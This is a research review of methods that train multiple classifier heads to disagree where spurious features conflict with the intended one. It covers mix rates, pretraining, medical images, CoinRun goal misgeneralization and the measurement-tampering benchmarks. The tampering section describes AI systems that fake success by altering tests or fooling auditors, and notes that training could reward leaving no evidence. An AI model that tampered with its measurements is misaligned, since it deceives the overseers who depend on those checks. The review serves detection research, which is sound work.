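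One possible explanation is that the conflicts in the realistic datasets are lopsided. Daniels and colleagues used the pooled variant for these datasets, and on CelebA-CC the heads can nearly satisfy a low pooled bound without disagreeing on the few blond men. With a bound of 0.5, the heads have to disagree on many more images, which are more likely to include blond men. The extra mistakes this causes are spread over the large groups, where they lower average accuracy but may not lower worst-group accuracy. If this is right, the best bound depends on which kind of accuracy the user cares about. However, each setting has only three seeds, and worst-group accuracy is noisy.

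Gradually raising the bound is probably another part of the explanation. Daniels and colleagues start it at zero and increase it by the same amount every epoch (one pass through the data). They also ran ACE without this schedule, using the full bound from the start. The schedule made ACE with a bound of 0.5 much better at low mix rates, but only modestly helped ACE with a bound of 0.1.

A likely reason is that the heads can learn the two concepts from the clearest conflicts before the bound passes the true mix rate. The image networks trained for five epochs, so a bound rising to 0.5 would pass 0.1 in about the second or third epoch. Daniels and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best validation loss, which could be from before the bound did much harm. A user who doesn't know the mix rate should therefore raise the bound gradually, but this result doesn't show that a bound of 0.5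 is safe when the mix rate is much lower than 0.1.

### How fair the comparison is at 0.1

ACE had some advantages in this comparison. At a mix rate of 0.1, one of its two bounds exactly matched the true rate, because the experimenters set both the bound and the rate. A real user would have to estimate the rate.

ACE also requires choosing between the default and pooled variants. The default worked much better on the balanced datasets, and the pooled variant worked much better on the unbalanced ones. The main results use the better variant for each dataset. To make the same choice, a user would have to know whether the conflicts are unbalanced, which is even harder to determine than the mix rate when there are few conflicts.

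The weights on the deployment losses may have hurt the other methods. Daniels and colleagues tuned these weights at each dataset's default mix rate, usually close to 0.5, and kept them for the whole sweep because the best settings differed little in early experiments. DivDis's weight was 6 on Waterbirds-CC and 64 on MultiNLI-CC. When conflicts are rare, weights this large can make the total loss lower if the heads get some agreeing inputs wrong. D-BAT's weights were at most 0.3, but Daniels and colleagues expected its best weight to depend on the mix rate.

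Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since retuning at every mix rate hardly changed the pattern in Benoit and colleagues' experiments. But rerunning the ACE sweep with weights tuned at 0.1 would give a better estimate of how much ACE gains from its loss.

On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis learned the intended concept better than the competing one, even though ordinary training favors the competing one. A score that averages over both concepts therefore understates how useful DivDis is to someone who needs only the intended concept.

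### Finding the bound from validation loss

To choose the bound without deployment labels, Daniels and colleagues try a range of bounds and look for the point where the held-out loss starts to rise.

How much the deployment loss rises depends on how confident the heads are. Suppose the true mix rate is 0.1 and the user tries a bound of 0.12, so that one in six of the selected inputs is not a conflict. If the heads still predict the two concepts with 99% confidence, the average loss rises from 0.02 to 0.79. With 80% confidence, it rises from 0.45 to 0.68, which is much easier to miss among ordinary differences between training runs.

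Daniels and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST-CIFAR, its clothing version, Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. They varied the total bound and the bound for the rarer kind of conflict, then fitted a smooth surface to the resulting losses. The loss predicted the mix rate very well on the two artificial datasets and moderately well on the two realistic ones. A plausible reason is that the heads are less confident on real photographs.

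To choose a bound from the surface, they needed a rule for how much the loss can rise before a bound counts as too high. Picking the highest bound within the 20th percentile of the losses worked reasonably well. They call this threshold ad hoc because they chose it by looking at the true mix rates and the test results, which a user wouldn't have. Nobody has shown that the same threshold works on a new dataset or network. Elsewhere they describe it as 20% of the range of the losses, which can pick a different bound if a few settings have very high losses.

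Even with these problems, ACE is easier to tune than DivDis or D-BAT. Across five datasets, its total validation loss (on labelled source data and unlabelled deployment data) was almost perfectly correlated with its test accuracy. For DivDis and D-BAT, this correlation was good only when the mix rate suited the method. A user with rare conflicts could therefore tune ACE's other settings more reliably without deployment labels.

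Loss on source data alone is a bad guide to ACE's test performance. Runs with lower source loss tended to have more test errors, presumably because two heads that both use the easy concept fit the source labels best. For DivDis, source loss was unrelated to test performance. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that users could tune DivDis on held-out source data, but their datasets had less than complete correlation.

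### Nothing measured well below 0.1

The lowest mix rate in the ACE sweep is 0.1, also the lowest rate at which any method passed the HappyFaces threshold. The ACE study's test on tampered measurements also has conflicts at a rate of about 10%. No later result published by the end of 2026 appears to show a method learning both concepts at a clearly lower rate.

Stopping there makes practical sense because, with batches of 64 images and a separate bound for each kind of conflict, ACE selects nothing if the total bound is below about 3%. An experiment at a mix rate of 0.01 would need rarer conflicts, larger batches, and enough deployment data to contain a useful number of conflicts.

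## Experiments on other factors: the model, its pretraining and labelled conflicts

The lowest mix rate at which these methods have been shown to work is about 0.1, on particular networks and datasets. If changing the network affects the results as much as changing the mix rate does, there may be no single required fraction, and most of the evidence suggests there isn't one.

### Why disagreement is not enough

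Benoit and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that disagreement alone can't identify the intended concept. For *N* deployment inputs, there are 2*N* − 1 labellings such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none is correct on more than half. Heads that matched these labellings would be highly diverse but useless.

Four photographs are enough for an example.

| Labelling | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand |
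|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | cow | cow | camel | camel |
| Background | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Mixed | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| Constant | cow | cow | cow | cow |

Any two rows agree on exactly two photographs, so each of the three wrong rows is correct on half of them. Swapping "cow" and "camel" throughout each of the four rows gives four more wrong labellings, for a total of seven wrong labellings (2 × 4 − 1).

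The general proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of 2*N* binary strings of length *N* in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Such codes exist for some values of *N*, including every power of two. Flipping the digits at the same positions in every string doesn't change how many positions any two strings differ in. One string can therefore be made to match the correct labels this way, and the other 2*N* − 1 will still differ from them in at least half of their positions.

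At low mix rates the true pair doesn't meet the proposition's condition, because at a rate of 0.1 it agrees on 90% of inputs. But the problem remains on the conflicts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are conflicts, and two heads are right on the other 900 and disagree on every conflict. They can do this in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, only two of which match the true pair. In most of the others, each head is right on about half of the conflicts.

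The methods work only because training favours some of these labellings over others. To measure this, Benoit and colleagues labelled images with a trained head, trained two new networks on those labels from different starting weights, and recorded how often the two agreed on unseen images. High agreement means the labels follow a pattern that networks learn easily. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, random deployment labels gave an agreement of 0.63 and the correct labels gave 0.83. D-BAT's heads scored 0.82 and DivDis's 0.81, so both methods had found easily learned patterns.

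However, these were mostly not the intended pattern. D-BAT classified 60.1% of the test images correctly and DivDis 57.3%, where chance is 50%. On Waterbirds, DivDis reached 28.9% worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 81.3% with one pretrained on ImageNet, even though the agreement score was slightly lower with pretraining (0.86 instead of 0.91). Both networks learned something regular, but only the pretrained one learned to recognise the birds well.

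### Architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues then ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC in percent. ViT stands for vision transformer. The self-supervised methods learn from images without using their labels. All the pretraining used ImageNet.

| Network and pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
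|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| ViT, none | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (SwAV) | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (SimCLRv2) | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| ViT, self-supervised (MAE) | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| ViT, self-supervised (DINO) | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |
| ResNet-50, supervised, adversarially robust | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 |
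| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ViT, supervised | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |

The deployment data were the same in every row, yet DivDis's score ranges from 7.8% to 70.5%. That range is wider than the one the mix rate produced in the MNIST-CIFAR sweep, though average accuracy there could hardly fall below 50%. With the second-best network instead of the best, D-BAT scores 10.5 points lower and DivDis 21.1 points lower. On Office-Home, the same change lowers D-BAT's score by 17.3 points and DivDis's by 14.8.

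It is also hard to know in advance which network to use. The supervised ViT was the best network for both methods on Office-Home, where DivDis scored 70.7% with it, but DivDis scored only 22.7% with it on Waterbirds-CC. ImageNet accuracy doesn't reliably identify the best network either. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning but was well behind the best network in all four comparisons. The published results for DivDis and D-BAT on Waterbirds use the supervised ResNet-50, which is the best network in the table for both methods.

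Some of these differences are noisy, since each score averages three runs and the DivDis score with SwAV has a standard deviation of 16.9 points, but the overall spread is too large for noise to explain. Because the mix rate was fixed, the table doesn't show whether a better network needs fewer conflicts. To find out, someone would have to repeat the sweep at low mix rates with several pretrained networks.

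Adding heads did not make up for a worse network either when Benoit and colleagues tried it on Waterbirds-CC. With the second-best network for each method, D-BAT's second model scored 57.1%, and the next three scored 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5%. DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%. This isn't surprising, because each new head has to differ from the earlier ones, and there are many ways to do that without recognising a waterbird.

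### One deployment set, two mix rates

The mix rate also depends on the network, because it is defined for a pair of concepts and the network determines which competing concept is learned first. Suppose the cows in the source photographs also stand under cloudy skies and the camels under clear ones. In deployment, the ground conflicts with the animal in 10% of photographs and the sky conflicts with it in 30%. The mix rate is then 0.1 for a network that learns the ground first and 0.3 for one that learns the sky first.

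Benoit and colleagues built an experiment around this effect. They split CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five to get the intended labels. Then they took two other labellings of the same images, one that a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a simple fully connected network) learns especially easily and one that a ResNet18 does. The source data were about 12,000 images on which all three labellings agree. With the source data fixed, they made two deployment sets of about 24,000 images each and trained D-BAT on both.

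| Mix rate with the MLP's easy labelling | Mix rate with the ResNet18's easy labelling | MLP accuracy | ResNet18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 55.4 | 77.0 |

In the first deployment set, the MLP's first model learns a rule that is wrong on every image, so a second model that always disagrees with it is right. The ResNet18's first model learns a rule that is right half the time, so a second model that always disagrees with it does no better than chance. In the second set, the two networks' results are reversed. When the researchers gradually changed one set into the other, each network's accuracy moved in a roughly straight line between its two values.

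A second pair of architectures gave a weaker version of the same result. A ViT scored 76.4% on the dataset that suited it and 68.1% on the other, and a ResNet18 scored 79.0% and 58.1%. Benoit and colleagues built these datasets to produce a reversal, so the results don't show how often one would happen by accident. They also tested only D-BAT, and only at mix rates of 0.5 and above. Still, the experiment shows that the mix rate doesn't depend only on the deployment data. If the network relies on the sky, labelling photographs for animal and ground won't measure the relevant mix rate.

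### Similar concepts and uneven conflicts

A strong tendency to learn the simpler concept causes the original problem, but it also helps D-BAT, whose first model may otherwise blend the two concepts.

In the two-dimensional example from the theory section, the line that separates the source data with the widest margin is the diagonal through the two quadrants of conflicts. This line cuts each group of conflicts in half. A second model that disagrees with it on every conflict also splits each group in half, so it matches neither concept.

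Daniels and colleagues think this is why D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate in their sweep, since some of their datasets have two concepts of similar difficulty. D-BAT's best mix rate is still 1 in theory, but reaching it doesn't help much if the first model has learned a blend of the two concepts.

ACE avoids this problem by training its heads together, but its performance depends on how evenly the conflicts are split between directions. Daniels and colleagues ran both ACE variants on all six datasets and found that the default worked better on balanced datasets and the pooled variant on unbalanced ones.

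In CelebA-CC, blond men are about 1% of deployment images at a mix rate of 0.5. With a bound of 0.5 and batches of 64, the default variant treats 16 images per batch as blond men, though on average fewer than one is. The pooled variant selects the 32 likeliest conflicts of either kind, which is about as many as the batch contains. On balanced data, the default's separate quotas help because they stop the heads from meeting the whole bound with cows on sand and no camels on grass. Two datasets with the same mix rate can therefore need different variants of the method.

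### A few labelled conflicts in the source data

Complete correlation is an extreme case, since real labelled data often contain a few exceptions, and a network can learn from these which concept is right. The original Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, of which 240 are conflicting (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land).

Daniels and colleagues ran ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on this version with the same settings as before, except that ACE used its full bound from the start. In the main test, they trained both heads on the bird labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations for the worst group.

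| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 and DivDis have similar worst-group accuracy, as the table's caption in the ACE paper says. The paper's text calls ACE's accuracy substantially higher, but the gap is 3.2 points and DivDis's scores vary by more than that. ACE is clearly better on the background, which it classifies almost 18 points more accurately than DivDis. Learning the background is difficult because a head that does so has to disagree with 5% of its training labels.

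With a bound of 0.1, ACE barely improves on ordinary training in the worst group. If the deployment images were the usual Waterbirds ones, with a mix rate of 0.5, this bound was a fifth of the true rate and required too little disagreement. A method can gain little even from plenty of unlabelled conflicts and some labelled ones.

In a second test, one head trained on bird labels and the other on background labels. D-BAT's average bird accuracy rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, which supports the explanation that its first model usually learns a blend. Its worst-group accuracy rose only to 50.3%. ACE with a bound of 0.5 went from 70.9% to 75.6%, and DivDis hardly changed.

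The 240 labelled conflicts probably helped ordinary training too. It reached 51.1%, compared with the 30.1% that Benoit and colleagues got on Waterbirds-CC, though the two experiments differ in other ways. More labelled images in which the correlation is broken can give much better results. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, reached 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by retraining a network's last layer on such images. Someone who can collect these labelled images has little need for a method that uses unlabelled ones.

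### How many labelled counterexamples break a correlation

Language researchers have studied labelled conflicts more closely. A labelled conflict is more informative than an unlabelled one because it shows that the background rule is wrong, while an unlabelled conflict only gives the heads a place to disagree. If the required share of labelled conflicts varied widely between tasks, it would be even less likely that a fixed share of unlabelled conflicts would be enough for every task.

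It does vary widely. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The easy but wrong rule was to check whether the sequence contained the symbol 2. They replaced between 0% and 50% of the data with counterexamples, in which the 2 appeared but the intended rule gave the label 0.

When the intended rule was whether the sequence contained a 1, the network made no errors with counterexamples as only 0.1% of the data. When the rule was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large share of the data. Both rules predict the label perfectly, but the second is much harder to extract from the input. Lovering and colleagues measured this difficulty by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using a classifier that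 learns as it goes. The first rule took about 290 bits and the second about 398,000.

Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern in pretrained language models on 20 grammar tasks, such as judging whether a verb agrees with its subject when grammatical sentences also tend to be longer. For each task, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model was almost perfect. This share was smaller when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the misleading one, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. On some tasks the models needed no counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that extractability is the cause.

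Pretraining also changes how much decorrelated data is needed. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) compared versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. Nearly all could represent both grammatical and superficial features, but only those pretrained on more than a billion words tended to *use* the grammatical ones. Models with more pretraining needed fewer disambiguating examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding about extractability to models trained with reinforcement learning.

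These experiments don't show whether the share or the number of counterexamples matters. A share of 0.1% meant 200 examples in the number sequences but two in the grammar tasks, which had 2,000 sentences. Informal experiments in 2026 suggest that the number matters. Researchers fine-tuned a small language model on texts in which two features always coincided, such as being in Spanish and containing code. Using a single strength score for each of 37 features, they could correctly predict which feature the model would learn for about 92% of pairs. When they added counterexamples labelled by the weaker feature, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data.

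They also tried adding only one of the two kinds of conflict. The model then labelled the other kind correctly in 69% of pairs, and it failed mostly where the intended feature was much weaker, as with lying. So one kind of conflict is often enough, but not for the concepts that are hardest to learn. AI agents ran much of this work on AI-written text, and the figures are tentative.

If the number of labelled conflicts matters rather than their share, a low share is not a problem when there is enough data. This may not hold for unlabelled conflicts, because DivDis and D-BAT also push the heads apart on inputs where the concepts agree, and adding more of those inputs strengthens this unwanted effect.

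There may also be no sharp threshold. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces a habit of the language model Tülu 3, which tends to write "I hope it is correct" when answering two-part mathematics problems, to a group of training examples that contain the phrase. Varying the number of examples with and without the phrase changed how often the model used it. The model learned a probability of using the phrase, and counterexamples lowered that probability without ending the habit at a particular number.

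Training can also make better use of rare conflicts by repeating them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained game-playing agents on levels of which only a small share distinguished the right goal from a wrong one that otherwise earned the same reward. Its methods choose training levels by regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on the distinguishing levels, so in most cases the methods selected those levels more often. In one game, every regret-based method led to the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. Training on randomly drawn levels failed at shares where these methods succeeded.

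ACE uses a similar idea when it selects the inputs on which heads disagree most, but regret has the advantage of coming from the reward, which shows when the agent is wrong. When two heads disagree on a blurry photograph, there is no such signal, so repeating that photograph would only strengthen the mistake.

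## Tests on medical images, games and tampered measurements

In most experiments so far, researchers knew both concepts and could set how often they conflicted. Researchers have also tried DivDis and ACE on X-rays, tissue samples, a video game, and code that can hide its failures. These tasks are closer to real uses, but they provide less information about the mix rate because the researchers either chose it or didn't measure it.

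### Medical images

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a thin drain into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" also show a drain. A classifier that relies on the drain can do well on these X-rays, but it misses collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been treated yet. The conflicting inputs are X-rays that show a collapsed lung without a drain, or a drain without a collapsed lung.

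Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on CXR-14, a large collection of chest X-rays. They compared it with ordinary training and with pseudo-labelling, which also uses the unlabelled X-rays but trains a single classifier on its own predictions for them. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random X-ray with a pneumothorax higher than a random one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

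| Method | All pneumothorax cases | Cases with a drain | Cases without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

DivDis did better than the other methods on the cases without a drain, but it closed only about a tenth of the gap between cases with and without one. This gain is small given how favourable the unlabelled data were. Lee and colleagues sampled these data so that half the X-rays showed a drain. To do the same, a user would have to know which X-rays show drains, and would therefore already suspect the competing concept.

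Even with this sampling, the mix rate is unclear, because a healthy chest without a drain is not a conflict. If the equal split applied to all the X-rays, and every drain was in a patient with a collapsed lung, the mix rate could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The labelled X-rays probably included some conflicts too, since Lee and colleagues describe drains in many, not all, of the images of collapsed lungs.

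Their other medical test used Camelyon17, in which a classifier has to tell tumours from normal tissue in small patches of lymph node. The source data were 455,954 labelled patches, and the deployment data were 600,030 unlabelled patches from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled ones. DivDis got 90.4% of the test patches right. The best of five other methods that use unlabelled data got 86.7%, and the rest got between 67.7% and 77.9%.

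Lee and colleagues used the benchmark's official unlabelled set without resampling it, so nobody arranged the conflicts in this test. But nobody has identified the competing concept, so nobody can count the patches on which the two rules conflict. A network might rely on colour, for example, because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. The result is evidence that DivDis can help with data that haven't been resampled, but the mix rate could have been 2% or 40%.

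It is also hard to tell how much of the score comes from disagreement between heads, because Lee and colleagues' comparison doesn't include ordinary training. In the D-BAT experiments, an ordinary classifier got 80.3% on Camelyon17, better than four of the five alternatives to DivDis. Differences in training setup may therefore explain part of DivDis's lead.

### The coin and the end of the level

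CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used it to test which of two goals an agent learns. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agent still headed for the end of the level and often skipped the coin.

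Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied ACE to this problem. Their procedure had four steps:

1. An agent explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly to the right. It received no rewards, and the researchers saved the first 50 time steps of each level.
2. ACE compared these time steps with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training, and produced two candidate reward functions. One matched "go to the right" and the other matched "get the coin".
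3. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the right one.
4. The agent trained for 100,000 more time steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

They also tested a "prudent" agent, which skipped the third step and pursued the average of the two rewards. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over always moving right |
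|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, prudent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, with a person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

An agent that just moves right picks up the coin in over half the levels because the coin is often in its way, so the gains in the last column are a better measure of whether an agent seeks the coin. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had jumped over, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. With 50,000 levels, the sampling error is about 0.2 points. But Armstrong and colleagues report a single score for each agent, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between training runs.

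The mix rate depends on what counts as an input. Armstrong and colleagues placed the coins at random, so the two goals rewarded different behavior in nearly every new level. The mix rate is close to 1 if each level counts as one input. But ACE learned from individual time steps, and most time steps earn no reward under either goal. "Get the coin" gives a reward only when the agent first touches the coin, and "go to the right" only when it first reaches the end. The two rewards can therefore differ on at most two time steps per level, or 100 of the 2,500 (4%) that the researchers saved.

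That would be lower than any mix rate in the ACE sweep. However, Armstrong and colleagues don't give the share of conflicting time steps or explain how they sampled time steps for training. If they selected frames near the coin, for example, the rate could have been much higher. The CoinRun result is weak evidence that ACE can work below 0.1, but it doesn't establish a threshold.

The number of levels is more informative, because 50 is few for machine learning. Kahn (2023) reports in *Fortune* that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many. The coin was probably an easy concept to find, since it looks the same in every level and the researchers had deliberately changed only its position.

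### Measurements that an AI system can tamper with

The applied test with the best-documented low mix rate involves detecting false evidence of success. Suppose developers train an AI system to write programs, and they check its programs with automated tests. The system might write a correct program or alter the tests so that they pass anyway. A detector has to tell these two cases apart.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for this problem. Each input comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements are always right in the trusted part of each dataset. The untrusted part contains some fake successes, which are inputs where every measurement is positive but the outcome didn't occur.

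The intended concept is whether the outcome occurred, and the competing concept is whether all the measurements are positive. The source data are the trusted inputs, on which the two concepts always agree. The deployment data are the untrusted inputs, and the conflicts are the fake successes.

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two of the datasets. In Diamond in a Vault, each input is a short Python program in which a "vault" starts with a diamond inside. A "protector" and a "robber" then run code that changes the vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed contents. In a fake success, the robber removes the diamond, but other code makes the measurements return the same values as before.

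Each input in Generated Stories is a story written by GPT-4 about an AI system that has to make a certain profit. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. GPT-4 also decides whether the money is really there. In a fake success, the AI system in the story fools the auditor.

The following table gives the share of fakes in the training data of all four datasets, calculated from the proportions that Roger and colleagues report.

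| Dataset | Untrusted inputs | Fake successes | Share of untrusted inputs | Share of apparent successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a Vault | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 20% |
| Generated Stories | about 3,400 | about 500 | 15% | 45% |
| Function Correctness | about 102,000 | about 5,100 | 5% | 11% |
| Text Properties | about 4,000 | about 110 | 3% | 9% |

The mix rate is measured as a share of all untrusted inputs, so it is 0.1 for the diamond data. Daniels and colleagues give the rate of fakes as about 10%, which is easy to misread as a share of the apparent successes. One in five apparent successes is fake in the diamond data, and almost half are in the stories.

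Roger and colleagues set these rates by choosing how many examples of each kind to generate or keep. They made fakes 10% of the diamond training data, compared with 40% of the validation data, because they don't expect fakes to be common in reality. The 10% is not an estimate of how often real systems tamper.

### Conflicts in one direction

In nearly all the conflicts in this task, the measurements show an outcome that did not occur. They rarely miss an outcome that did occur, since an AI system has no reason to hide its own success, though in some of the stories another party tries to make a success look like a failure. Daniels and colleagues therefore changed ACE's loss so that it selects only inputs on which the measurement head outputs "yes" and the outcome head outputs "no".

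This removes the need to label inputs for head selection, because the intended head is the one that outputs "no" when the heads disagree. It also makes the missing kind of conflict less of a problem than it would be for cows and camels. A head could still fail on real successes with negative measurements, but a detector used only on apparent successes would never receive such inputs.

### Results on tampering

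Daniels and colleagues used two small language models, CodeGen-350M for the diamond data and Pythia-1B for the stories, and averaged their results over eight random seeds. They ran ACE with an assumed lower bound of 0.1 on the mix rate, which equals the true rate for the diamond data and is somewhat below the true rate for the stories. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

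Probing for evidence of tampering, a method from the original benchmark, scored highest on both datasets, at 0.985 and 0.961. ACE was within 0.01 of it on the diamond data. On the stories, ACE scored clearly below it but well above two simple baselines: training on trusted inputs alone and using the model's own prediction of the measurements. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but scored lower than ACE, especially on the stories.

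The winning method uses contradictions between measurements, which ACE and DivDis do not use. Tampering that partly fails produces such contradictions, for example when the vault has the right shine but the wrong hardness. The method trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to separate inputs with contradictory measurements from trusted ones. In the diamond data, 15% of the untrusted inputs have contradictory measurements, so the method gets 3,000 examples of something like tampering without human labelling.

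Those examples could become rare in practice. Roger and colleagues point out that training would reward an AI system for leaving no evidence, which could produce many successful fakes and very few failed attempts. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE may be useful in such cases, since it doesn't need the measurements to contradict each other. ACE may still have benefited indirectly from contradictory measurements, because the benchmark's procedure begins by training a model to predict the measurements on both trusted and untrusted inputs. If the ACE detector started from that model, those measurements had already shaped its features.

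The theory only partly predicts DivDis's lower scores. In the diamond data, 40% of untrusted inputs are real successes and 50% are apparent ones, so the two concepts would be independent at a mix rate of 0.5, five times the true rate. For the stories, that rate is about 0.39, less than three times the true rate. DivDis was further behind ACE on the stories even though this mismatch is smaller. The stories dataset is much smaller, and its concepts may be harder to learn, so the mix rate is probably not the main reason for the difference.

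### Disagreement about difficulty

The untrusted inputs also differ from the trusted ones in ways unrelated to tampering. Roger and colleagues generated the trusted diamond programs from 29 easy templates and added 76 hard templates for the untrusted ones. The trusted stories are in simple English, and the untrusted ones are more complicated. This difference is realistic, because people can usually vouch only for cases they understand, but it gives the heads another way to disagree.

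In the diamond data, a bound of 0.1 requires the heads to disagree on 2,000 of the 20,000 untrusted programs. The outcome head could produce these disagreements by outputting "no" whenever an apparently successful program looks complicated. It would still fit all the trusted labels, since no trusted program uses a hard template. The untrusted data contains 8,000 real successes, so such a head could satisfy ACE's loss without tracking the diamond.

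A head like this could still score well. Roger and colleagues tested a method that only looks for strangeness. It trains a classifier to separate trusted successes from untrusted apparent successes, and it scored 0.91 on the diamond data because the fakes tended to look stranger than the real successes. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a detector has learned to tell whether the diamond is in the vault. Daniels and colleagues propose combining ACE with methods that make a network represent source and deployment inputs more similarly, but didn't test this.

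### Rarer fakes

The two datasets that Daniels and colleagues left out have mix rates of about 0.05 and 0.03, so they could provide the missing evidence below 0.1. They are also harder. The task in Function Correctness is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is really correct. None of Roger and colleagues' methods did well on it, and even a model trained on the true labels had trouble. Text Properties is an artificial puzzle about edited texts. Their best method beat the simple baselines there but scored far below a model trained on the true labels. A poor result for ACE on either dataset could therefore be due to the difficulty of the task instead of the shortage of conflicts.

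The diamond data would be better for this purpose, because Roger and colleagues can generate as many programs as they like. They varied the shares of fake and real successes and found that the method that looks for contradictory measurements and the one that looks for strangeness both stayed accurate throughout. Another method, which removes information about the measurements from the model's activations, beat both when fakes were common relative to real successes. Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with ACE or DivDis.

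A given score is also less useful when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real successes. About 82% of its warnings are correct when there is one fake for every four real successes, as in the diamond data, but only about 15% are correct when there is one for every 99. The score these studies use is the same in both cases because it is calculated by comparing one real success with one fake, regardless of how common each is.

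### How often features come apart in data nobody arranged

Some of the earlier datasets have mix rates that nobody chose. For example, gender and hair colour conflict in 44% of the CelebA validation photographs. But researchers made the source data completely correlated by deleting every conflict, so that figure doesn't show how common conflicts are in deployment data when a real training set happens to contain none.

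*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of misleading features in standard test sets. On these test sets, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually more accurate in a new setting too. Many researchers have concluded from this that features which help in training and hurt elsewhere are rare. Salaudeen and colleagues suspected that averaging over the whole test set was hiding these features.

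Their method, OODSelect, trains hundreds or thousands of different models on the same source data and records which test inputs each one gets right. It then searches for a subset of the test set on which models with higher source accuracy do worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. They checked each subset with models they hadn't used to find it. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower between source accuracy and subset accuracy.

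| Test set | Inputs | Largest reversed subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
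| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. Random subsets kept the usual positive correlation, so the reversal isn't just a result of using fewer inputs. Difficulty doesn't explain it either, since the correlation was close to zero on the inputs that models got wrong most often.

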